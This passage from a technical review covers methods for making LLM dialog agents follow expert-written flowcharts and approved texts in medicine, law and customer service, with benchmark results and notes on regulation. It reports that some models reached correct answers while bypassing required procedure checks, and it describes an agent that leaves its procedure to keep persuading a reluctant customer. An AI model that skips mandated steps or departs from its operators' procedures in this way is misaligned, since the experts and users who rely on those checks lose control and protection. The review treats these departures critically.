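Zou and colleagues compared this design with a simpler one that puts the whole flowchart in the prompt and asks the model to follow it. They used 484 dialogs based on 12 troubleshooting flowcharts, with another language model playing the user. In 134 of the dialogs, the user's first message had already answered some questions, so the conversation should have started further along. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 were:

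| Measure | Flowchart in the prompt | Separate tool |
|---|---|---|
| Right start when the user had already answered questions | 67.91% | 24.62% |
| Right final node | 87.16% | 91.92% |
| Every required node, in the right order | 79.29% | 90.88% |

The tool made the agent more reliable but worse at skipping nodes. In three quarters of the conversations that should have started later, FloCA started at the wrong node, usually one too early. The last measure doesn't penalize this, because it counts missing nodes as failures but ignores extra ones. A clinic might accept this, since an extra question does less harm than a missing one, but patients would notice the repetition.

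The tool's guarantee explains little of the improvement. When the researchers let GPT-5 choose the next node but showed it only the current node and its neighbors, 90.26% of dialogs still covered every required node, three fewer dialogs than before. When they let it choose the starting node from the whole flowchart, the figure fell to 83.02%. Most of the gain seems to come from the cautious start and from showing the model one small part of the flowchart at a time. The guarantee is still valuable in a sensitive domain because it covers rare cases that may not appear in a test of 484 dialogs.

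FloCA can still take the wrong link if the model misreads a reply. Such errors spoiled 8.07% of dialogs with GPT-5 and 16.14% with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. The agent also can't go back, so a user who corrects an earlier answer stays on the wrong branch.

### Medical flowcharts with three agents

In *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) apply the same division of labor to medicine. Self-triage means deciding for yourself how urgently you need care. The researchers converted 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's family medical guide of 2011 into graphs and assigned the work to three agents, all based on language models:

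- The retrieval agent chooses a flowchart from the patient's age, sex and main complaint. If none fits, the system tells the patient to seek medical attention.
- The decision agent reads each reply and fills in four fields: whether the reply is on topic, whether it answers the question, whether the answer is yes or no, and whether the patient sounds uncertain. The system moves on only after a certain yes or no.
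- The chat agent rewrites the text of the next node in a friendly tone, or asks again if the reply was unclear.

The retrieval agent picked the right flowchart for 84.66% of the opening statements. The right one was among the three closest matches for 95.29%, so Liu and colleagues suggest also showing patients those three. This would help only if patients can recognize which flowchart applies to them, and someone with both chest pain and shortness of breath may not be able to.

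The decision agent handled 99.10% of 37,200 replies acceptably, including those it wrongly marked as uncertain, since the system then asks again instead of moving on. The dangerous error is a confident misreading, which happened with 1.89% of short, clear replies. If the errors were independent, the agent would misread at least one of ten such replies from a patient about 17% of the time. The real risk may be lower, because one of the models that wrote the test replies often phrased a "yes" indirectly.

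Language models wrote all the test messages, and no patients took part. The researchers tested retrieval and navigation separately, so they don't report how often a whole conversation ended with the right advice. The system can't yet detect when it has chosen the wrong flowchart, and even perfect navigation of the wrong flowchart leads to advice for a different complaint.

### Letting the model add its own questions

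*Using Medical Algorithms for Task-Oriented Dialogue in LLM-Based Medical Interviews* (Reis, Henriques and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets the language model extend the graph during the conversation. The system takes a patient's medical history in an emergency department and writes a report for the doctor, but gives the patient no advice.

The interview starts with eleven general questions, such as "Are you currently taking any medications?" The researchers derived them from 1,020 diagnostic guides in the journal *American Family Physician* and set the priority of each by hand. After every reply, the language model either closes the question or writes follow-up questions, which the program adds to the graph as new nodes. If a patient mentions discomfort, for example, the model can ask where it is and how long it has lasted. The interview normally ends when the patient has given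 enough detail in each of ten areas, such as allergies and family history.

This design suits problems that no expert has mapped out in advance, but experts control only the opening questions. Nobody checks a follow-up question before the patient reads it. The rule for ending the interview can't detect a missing follow-up, because it counts a whole area as covered after one good answer.

Five physicians tried the system and rated the usability of its patient interface at 86 out of 100 and its doctor interface at 88.5. The researchers did not test whether the interviews collected the right information, and no patients took part.

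### A written procedure as guidance

*ChatSOP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) guides a language model with a procedure that the model does not have to follow. The procedure is a graph of agent actions and user states for a task such as activating a bank card. Before each turn, the agent simulates several ways the conversation could continue. It takes candidate actions from both the procedure and the language model, has the model rate how logical each one is, and carries out the action with the best score. The language model then writes the reply.

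The agent can leave the procedure if another action looks better. Li and colleagues present this as an advantage. In their example, the agent keeps trying to persuade a reluctant customer after using all the procedure's suggestions. An expert in a sensitive domain might see this freedom as the main drawback.

The researchers compared three versions on 931 dialogs. A turn counted as right if the agent chose the same action as in the reference dialog, and a dialog only if every turn was right:

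| GPT-4o with | Right turns | Right dialogs |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 69.64% | 22.72% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 82.09% | 43.39% |
| Procedure and simulation | 86.37% | 46.29% |

The procedure itself brought most of the improvement. Simulation added only about three percentage points to the share of correct dialogs, and with the open model Llama3-70B it raised the cost per turn from $0.055 to $0.456 and the time per turn from 2.6 to 19.5 seconds. A procedure in the prompt doesn't always help, since it lowered the same model's share of correct turns from 65.43% to 52.24%.

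In the complete system, a language model also drafts the procedure from a description of the task. An expert would have to check the draft, because the best model scored 77 out of 100 on reproducing the paths in the reviewed procedures.

### How much control survives

The table shows how much control each system gives the expert over wording, order and conditions, starting with the strictest.

| System | Wording | Order | Conditions |
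|---|---|---|---|
| Väth and Vu | Expert's texts only | Follows the expert's links but skips many texts | Checked if the agent asks, otherwise the model's guess |
| Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues | Approved sentences only | Mostly left to the model | Code enforces a few, the prompt requests the rest |
| Zou and colleagues | Model rewrites the expert's text | Code enforces it | Code enforces them, as the model reads the replies |
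| Liu and colleagues | Model rewrites the expert's text | Code enforces it | The same, and only after a certain yes or no |
| Reis and colleagues | Model writes the follow-up questions | Priorities for the opening questions only | None for follow-up questions |
| Li and colleagues | Model writes everything | Procedure suggests it | Procedure suggests them |

The best choice depends on which kind of control an expert needs most. A lawyer who has to approve every sentence could use either of the first two systems. A triage service that must ask about emergencies first would do better with enforced steps, but it would then need to check the rewritten texts. For example, adding "You can probably" to "Leave out the missed dose of A" may tempt a patient to take the tablet.

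The expert could combine the strictest parts of these designs. FloCA's tool would work just as well if it displayed the expert's text instead of a rewritten version. The agent would sound stiffer, but the expert would control both the wording and the steps. FloCA's way of starting would still let the agent skip some questions.

### Rules in code and rules in prompts

A developer can write a rule such as "ask for the medicine before giving advice" into the program or into the prompt. A rule in the program prevents advice from appearing until the program has recorded a medicine, whereas a language model will probably follow a rule in the prompt but might not. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) argues that this difference remains however good the model is, because a model samples each decision from probabilities. Adding more rules to the prompt doesn't solve the problem, since past a certain point they compete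 for the model's attention.

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested four open models on business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods, in 15,475 trials. In one condition, the prompt contained the whole procedure. In the other, a server released each step only after the model had reported the previous one as done.

A trial counted as following the procedure if the model used at least half of the expected tools. Depending on the model, this happened in 76% to 95% of trials with the procedure in the prompt and in 95% to 99% with the server.

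Some models reached the right answer without the required checks. In a task about verifying businesses, 31% to 49% of each model's correct answers bypassed the procedure when it was in the prompt. A test that scores only final answers would count these as successes. A medical agent might give the right advice about a missed dose without finding out which medicine the patient takes, and then give the same advice to another patient for whom it is wrong.

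The server had only weak control over the model. It enforced the order of the instructions but relied on the model's own report that a step was complete. The threshold of half the tools is also lenient. When Schabert and Peters required every expected tool, two of the models scored slightly lower with the server than without it (84% instead of 87%, and 83% instead of 89%). They warn that these stricter figures are uncertain too, because the benchmark doesn't list which tools each task needs.

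Step-by-step delivery also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much. It raised the smallest model's rate of correct, procedure-following answers from 61.0% to 67.5% but didn't help the three larger models on this measure. On two procedures with many branches, the average rate fell by 21.6 and 14.0 points, apparently because the models couldn't look ahead. Dialog trees consist mostly of branches, so a server for them should use the user's answer to choose the next step, as FloCA's tool does.

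Other tests also show models departing from written procedures. *Compile, Then Page* (2026) reports that the best official result on a set of banking tasks was 82.4%, and the best accuracy in deciding when to refuse a request was 90.7%. *The Behavior Gap* (Baidya, Das and Gao, 2025) compared language models with human experts in three kinds of service conversation and found that the models differed more from the experts as the tasks became more complex. In the hardest kind, real product support, GPT-4o's choice of tools scored 0.139, where 1 is perfect agreement with the experts.

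Most of these tests used older or open models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may follow prompts more closely. If they do, prompts would be good enough for more services. But a clinic with thousands of patients would still have to decide how many departures from the expert's structure it could tolerate, whereas a correct check in code allows none.

Blocking an action can leave an agent stuck if it isn't told what to do instead. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns a company's manual into a program that blocks forbidden actions and suggests permitted ones, based on what has already happened. With this program, small open models followed the manual more often than commercial models without it. *PolicyGuide* (2026) describes a separate checker that tells the agent which required steps are still missing.

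### Masks over tokens

Constrained decoding applies the idea of an action mask to a language model's output. A language model writes text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. A program works out which tokens could continue a valid output and masks the others, so the model can't produce anything outside the permitted format.

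The format can be a list of response numbers. If the missed-dose agent may output only a number from 1 to 9, the list is an action set. If the program shortens the list at each turn to the responses whose conditions hold, this has the same effect as the action mask in a Hybrid Code Network. *PolicyGuide* mentions an agent, FLAP, that uses constrained decoding to enforce whole workflows.

Masking one token at a time can distort the model's choice between complete outputs. Suppose the permitted labels are "dose missed" and "nurse", and a patient has taken two tablets by mistake. The model gives the first word "dose" a probability of 0.7 and "nurse" 0.3. After "dose", it gives "doubled" 0.9 and "missed" 0.1. Without masking, "dose missed" therefore has a probability of 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07, and "nurse" is more than four times as likely.

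But "doubled" isn't on the list. Once the model has written "dose", the mask leaves only "missed", whose probability rises to 1. The agent now outputs "dose missed" with probability 0.7 and treats the double dose as a missed one. The developer can prevent this by giving each response a single-token label, or by comparing the probabilities of the complete labels.

Even without such distortion, constrained decoding controls only the form of an output. Reis and colleagues use a schema, a description of the permitted fields and values, to ensure that the language model returns a decision and a list of questions, but the schema doesn't restrict the content of those questions. The four fields in Liu and colleagues' triage system are more restrictive because each accepts only "yes" or "no", but the decision agent could still choose the wrong one.

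The same limit applies to an agent that chooses from approved sentences. Pornpichitsuwan and colleagues point out that a closed catalogue rules out unsafe language but does not ensure that the model picks the right entry at the right moment. Similarly, a schema can require a whole number of hours between 0 and 48, but it would accept a 5 that the model took from "my 5 o'clock tablet".

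## What do subject experts gain, and what is left for them to do?

When an agent picks from prepared texts, subject experts can approve every text in advance, trace an answer to its place in the tree, correct it there, and replay old conversations to see what the correction changed. All four are much harder with an agent that writes its own replies. But experts usually need some help from a programmer:

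| Task | What makes it possible | The expert's part | The programmer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve texts | A complete list of action templates or node texts | Writes and approves them | Connects the slots to the right data |
| Trace an answer | A tree and a log of the nodes visited | Follows the path | Builds the log and the display |
| Correct an answer | A single node, template or table entry to edit | Edits it | Changes any condition written in code |
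| Replay conversations | Saved messages and a program that compares replies | Decides which changes are right | Builds the program |

How much work the programmer does depends largely on where the conditions are written. In a Hybrid Code Network, a programmer codes them into the action mask, whereas in a dialog tree the expert draws them as links. To change the limit for medicine A from 12 hours to 10, a nurse can relabel two links in the missed-dose tree, but would need a programmer to change it in a mask.

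### Approving texts in advance

An expert can read all nine of the missed-dose agent's texts in a minute. An agent that generates its replies has no such list, so an expert can only read a sample and hope the rest are similar.

A model given an approved text may still depart from it. *In With the Old* (Lauritsen and Westermann, 2026) tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, on an employment contract template with fixed wording, slots and one optional section. The model asked for missing details, then wrote each contract. Only one of its five contracts followed the instructions, although none contained an invented fact. Five contracts are a small sample, and newer models would probably do better. But older document software can't make this mistake, because it copies the wording and fills in the slots. LawHelp Interactive, a free US service, has used such software to produce more than a million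 sets of legal documents a year.

Businesses want this kind of control too. Giannone, Bellomaria and colleagues (2019), in *Iride*, describe a commercial platform for building dialog agents and report that companies usually have to certify what their agents tell customers.

Experts should read each text after several different user messages, including ones they didn't expect, because its meaning can depend on the message it answers. Tessa, the eating-disorder chatbot, asked users whether they could think of people who were attractive and happy but not thin. If they couldn't, it replied, "This is a common misinterpretation." Chan and colleagues found that this reply worked after a plain "no" but seemed to dismiss the opinions that some users had written instead. The team rewrote it to state which belief was mistaken.

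*DIAGRAPH* (Väth, Vanderlyn and Vu, 2023) presents a free graphical editor for dialog trees from the researchers who developed Conversational Tree Search (CTS). Its texts can include slots for stored values, arithmetic and figures from an uploaded table, so one node can give the daily allowance for any country and length of trip. The expert who approves that node's text must also check the formula and the table.

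### Tracing and correcting answers

In DIAGRAPH, experts can test a conversation in a window beside the tree. The editor moves to the node whose text is on the screen, and a panel lists the values the agent has stored. If the agent gives the wrong advice about medicine B, the expert can see whether the text is wrong, a link leads to the wrong node, or the agent stored the wrong number of hours.

This works best when the agent follows simple rules. DIAGRAPH's standard agent visits every node on the path and uses a language model only to match the user's replies to the expert's answers. If a trained network selects which nodes to skip, the expert can still see which links it followed, but not why.

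When experts find a mistake, they can correct the node, and DIAGRAPH's test agent uses the new version from the next turn. If the agent generated its own responses, they could change its instructions or the documents it uses, but it might still make the same mistake in different words.

An expert can correct an answer in one place only if it appears once in the tree. The missed-dose tree asks "How many hours late?" twice, so an expert who rewords the question has to remember to change both copies. DIAGRAPH offers hidden nodes that store values or choose a link based on them. The expert could store the medicine, ask about the hours once and use a hidden node to select the advice. This makes the tree easier to maintain, but the expert then has to work with variables and conditions, which is close to programming.

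Experts also need to know who changed what. *DiagLink* (2026) describes a diagnostic system in which experts edit a network of medical facts. The editing tool highlights each new or changed item and records its source and the time of the change. A record like this might have settled the dispute over whether Tessa's designers wrote its advice about "healthy" snacks.

### Replaying old conversations

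Regression testing means repeating old tests after a change to find anything that used to work but no longer does. Conversation Learner, Microsoft's tool for converting dialog trees, has a module for this. Shukla and colleagues recommend running it after each round of corrections, before users talk to the agent again.

Suppose a clinic lowers the limit for medicine A from 12 hours to 10 and replays 500 saved conversations. The advice should change only for patients who were at least 10 but less than 12 hours late with A. If a patient who asked about medicine B also gets different advice, the edit has introduced an error.

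These tests take much less work when the replies are fixed texts, because a computer can find every changed reply by exact text comparison. In the customer-support test of Conversation Learner, this meant people did not have to read most of the conversations. An agent that generates its replies may phrase the same advice differently each time, so a person or another model has to judge whether each difference matters.

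Tessa's history shows why regression testing is useful. In January 2020, Chan and colleagues added a reminder for users who hadn't entered an ID number. The chatbot then kept contacting people who had asked it to stop. One user typed "STOP" and later "NO MORE MESSAGES", and confirmed the request, but still received the reminder again. If the team had added the reminder to a saved conversation with a user who unsubscribes and replayed it, they would probably have found the fault before release.

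DIAGRAPH lets experts download conversations and test a tree by hand, but Väth and colleagues describe no automatic replay. A clinic using DIAGRAPH would need a programmer to add that feature.

### Experts who drew their own trees

Three employees of a university's travel-reimbursement department used DIAGRAPH to build an agent for their colleagues. None had worked with chatbots before. They collected common questions, then worked with the researchers to sort them and build the first version. The employees then expanded the tree to 194 nodes on their own. University staff held about 2,000 conversations with the agent during the first test phase.

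The three experts gave DIAGRAPH an average of 82 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, where the average score is 69. Another 19 people received only a tutorial and had 15 to 30 minutes to build their own agent. All of them succeeded, and they rated the tool 75.

These results show that people without programming skills can draw a tree and find the tool pleasant to use. Väth and colleagues didn't count mistakes, so the results don't show whether the trees were correct. They also didn't report how many hours the travel experts spent.

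Lawyers have built large trees too. *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) describes a tool for tenants and landlords in Quebec. Legal experts without technical training learned to use its editor in a few minutes, then wrote 127 question blocks and 146 blocks with legal conclusions. They could check what a user would see by following the tree like a flowchart. The tool received more than 20,000 visits in under two years.

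The legal experts had to learn the editor and find out how judges decide cases, and the second task was probably harder. In disputes about bedbugs, for example, judges considered whether the landlord had acted quickly and whether the tenant had cooperated, although the legislation mentions neither. A good editor makes it easier to enter such knowledge, but someone still has to read the judgments to find it.

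### Does experience in writing dialogs help?

Xompero, Mastromattei and colleagues (2021), in *Every time I fire a conversational designer*, tested how much a rule writer's experience matters. Two experts with more than five years of work on dialog systems and three juniors with a week of training each wrote one set of rules for a restaurant agent after reading five example dialogs, and another after reading ten more.

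CLINN combines these rules with a neural agent. Each rule has conditions and a result, which replaces the network's own result when the conditions match. For instance, if the user asks for Thai food and the agent has already recorded "west" as the area, a rule makes the agent record both.

The table shows how often the agent got every detail of the user's request right when it used the rules each person wrote after reading 15 dialogs. The network trained on 300 dialogs, and the figures that include it are averages over six training runs.

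| Author of the rules | Network and rules | Rules alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | – |
| Each of the three juniors | 61.63% | 45.7% |
| Second expert | 62.50% | 45.3% |
| First expert | 64.13% | 44.6% |

Having any rules mattered more than who wrote them. The juniors' rules raised the result by about 5 percentage points, and the experts' rules added another 1 to 2.5 points. After five dialogs, all five authors' rules worked about equally well, but the experts learned more from the ten extra dialogs.

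Rules were most valuable when data was scarce. According to Xompero and colleagues, the network did about as well with expert rules and 450 training dialogs as it did with 1,200 dialogs and no rules. They conclude that companies should spend more on experienced designers and less on collecting dialogs. But the rules mainly helped the agent record what users wanted. Its score for choosing what to do next rose only from 43.75 to about 45 out of 100.

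The figures in the table also come from a version of the program that ignored some of the rules' conditions. When every condition had to match, the juniors' rules brought almost no improvement (57.08%), and the first expert's result fell to 59.60%, apparently because the rules were too narrow for new conversations. Ignoring a condition may be acceptable when someone is looking for a restaurant, but a medical agent can't ignore whether a patient takes medicine A or B.

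The two experts often disagreed. Only 43% of all the action rules they wrote after 15 dialogs appeared in both sets. Two nurses might also draw quite different trees for the same problem, and a clinic would need someone to choose between them.

The study doesn't show how well nurses or lawyers would write rules, because its experts knew how to design conversations and recommending restaurants takes no special training. But it suggests that these professionals might benefit from working with an experienced designer.

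### The time it takes to write and maintain an agent

Legal aid groups have long used guided interviews, which are programs that ask questions and fill in a court form. Steenhuis, Colarusso and Willey (2023), in *Weaving Pathways for Justice with GPT*, estimate that creating one can take hundreds of hours. A tool that helps tenants in Massachusetts fight eviction took about a year to build. It contains 1,100 lines of code, about 30,000 words in the files that define the interview, and 13 documents with another 13,000 words.

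This effort limits how many problems an organization can cover. During the pandemic, more than 200 volunteers helped the same team put about 30 important legal procedures online. Nearly 800 Massachusetts forms remained when the volunteers left.

Language models can reduce this work by drafting texts for an expert to approve. Steenhuis and colleagues had GPT models turn name-change forms from 12 jurisdictions into interviews. The program wrote questions for 62% to 69% of the fields overall, but only 27% on the worst form. Some mistakes were easy to overlook, such as treating ZIP codes as numbers, which dropped the zero at the start of every Massachusetts code. One wrong label could also lead to a wrong question and then a wrong series of screens.

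These were early models, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. An expert would still have to check for them, but could do so before any user saw the text. This makes using a language model to write drafts much safer than letting it generate text freely during a conversation.

The experts' work continues after release. Tessa's designers reviewed more than 150,000 messages but spent at most about 1.4 seconds on each, so they must have skimmed most of them and could easily have missed a harmful reply that looked normal. The team could change texts without help but needed the company's engineers to fix many technical faults. Chan and colleagues recommend regular reviews even after a chatbot is supposedly finished.

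### Gaps and mistakes in the expert's own content

Experts may not know which problems users will bring. In JusticeBot, 52% of tenants and 52% of landlords chose "Other" when the tool asked about their problem. Some may have overlooked the right category, but many probably had a problem that the tree didn't cover. The designers point out that these users lost little because they spent only about 30 seconds on the site. Thousands also described their problem, which helped the designers decide what to add next.

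Subject experts don't always write clearly. *Behavior Emotion Therapy System and You* describes BETSY, a chatbot for people with mild to moderate anxiety. Its experts first filled the dialog tree with professional jargon, and the chatbot kept answering questions with more questions. An engineer persuaded them to use everyday language, which made the replies shorter and more relevant.

Revision doesn't always remove mistakes. In *Computer-assisted medical history taking prior to patient consultation*, a computer questioned patients before an appointment and drafted a text for the doctor. One physician reported errors in 40 of 77 texts (52%). After the developers revised the system, the physician reported errors in 70% of the texts in a second round with 46 questionnaires. Chance, different patients or stricter judgment could explain the increase, so it doesn't prove that the revision made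 the system worse. The physician still found that the system made the work much faster. A patient alone with a dialog agent usually can't correct its mistakes the way a doctor can correct a faulty draft before using it.

Users who misjudge their own situation can also get a correct text that doesn't apply to them. JusticeBot asks landlords whether a tenant is "frequently late" with the rent, which the law doesn't define precisely. To help them decide, the tool shows summaries of up to five cases in which a judge found the tenant frequently late and up to five in which the judge didn't. A landlord who still answers wrongly may get the wrong information, even if every text and link is correct.

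### How errors add up along a path

If an agent makes each choice correctly with probability p and its errors are independent, it makes k choices in a row correctly with probability

pᵏ

If a conversation involves five choices and each is right 95% of the time, all five will be right in about 77% of conversations (0.95⁵). About 226 of 1,000 patients would have at least one wrong choice. For 95% of patients to have no wrong choices, each choice would have to be right about 99% of the time.

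Mistakes in the content further reduce the share of patients who get a correct answer by the right path. If 2% of the final answers are out of date, it falls from 77.4% to 75.8%.

In practice, some questions cause more errors than others. Suppose the agent chooses correctly 99% of the time on four of the five questions, but only 80% of the time on the other. The overall success rate is again about 77%. If the expert rewords the difficult question and the agent's accuracy on it rises to 99%, the overall rate rises to 95%. The expert can find that question by tracing failed conversations through the tree.

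Another remedy is for the agent to read the recorded facts back to patients before giving advice. This could work because patients usually know which medicine they take. If they notice four out of five errors and the agent corrects them, the number of patients with an uncorrected error falls from 226 to about 45.

### Do regulators treat fixed and generated text differently?

Fixed text doesn't exempt a therapy product from regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some mental health software as medical devices. The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) summarizes a meeting of its advisory committee on November 6, 2025. An FDA official explained that existing rules cover digital therapies without AI that patients use alongside their usual care. Makers of these products have to validate the software, analyze its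 hazards, label it properly and run well-controlled clinical trials.

The same official said that generative products raise new questions about trials, such as what to compare the product with and how long to follow patients. By then, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, but none that used generative AI for mental health.

According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the advisers discussed an imaginary therapy device whose language model produces "unique outputs". They wanted its makers to address the risks of invented statements, bias and changes in the data over time, and wanted trials to consider false negatives, such as failing to recognize that a patient is in danger. Approved texts prevent invented statements, but an agent that uses them can still miss a patient in danger.

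Neither document discusses an agent whose language model only chooses among approved texts. Such an agent uses AI but never shows patients generated text, so it doesn't clearly belong with either kind of product. The committee only advises the FDA, and its views concern mental health rather than medicine in general.

At the meeting, Nicholas Jacobson, a coauthor of the Tessa study, described how experts work on Therabot, a chatbot that generates its replies. They wrote the training conversations themselves because earlier versions, trained on online forums and therapy transcripts, had given unsafe or useless replies. During Therabot's clinical trial, staff monitored every message in nearly real time. The experts therefore still had to write, and they also had to supervise the replies as they appeared because nobody could approve them in advance.

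US law distinguishes legal information, which anyone may provide, from legal advice, which is generally reserved for lawyers. Lauritsen and Westermann warn that some strict defenders of this rule already think conventional programs with a lot of guidance come close to giving advice. A chatbot that helps people write statements for a court might also be accused of practicing law without a license or coaching a witness. JusticeBot's designers limit it to information by having it show users how judges decided earlier cases, without predicting how a judge will decide theirs. Even if a lawyer approves the wording, a fixed sentence such as "You should contest this eviction" could still count as advice.
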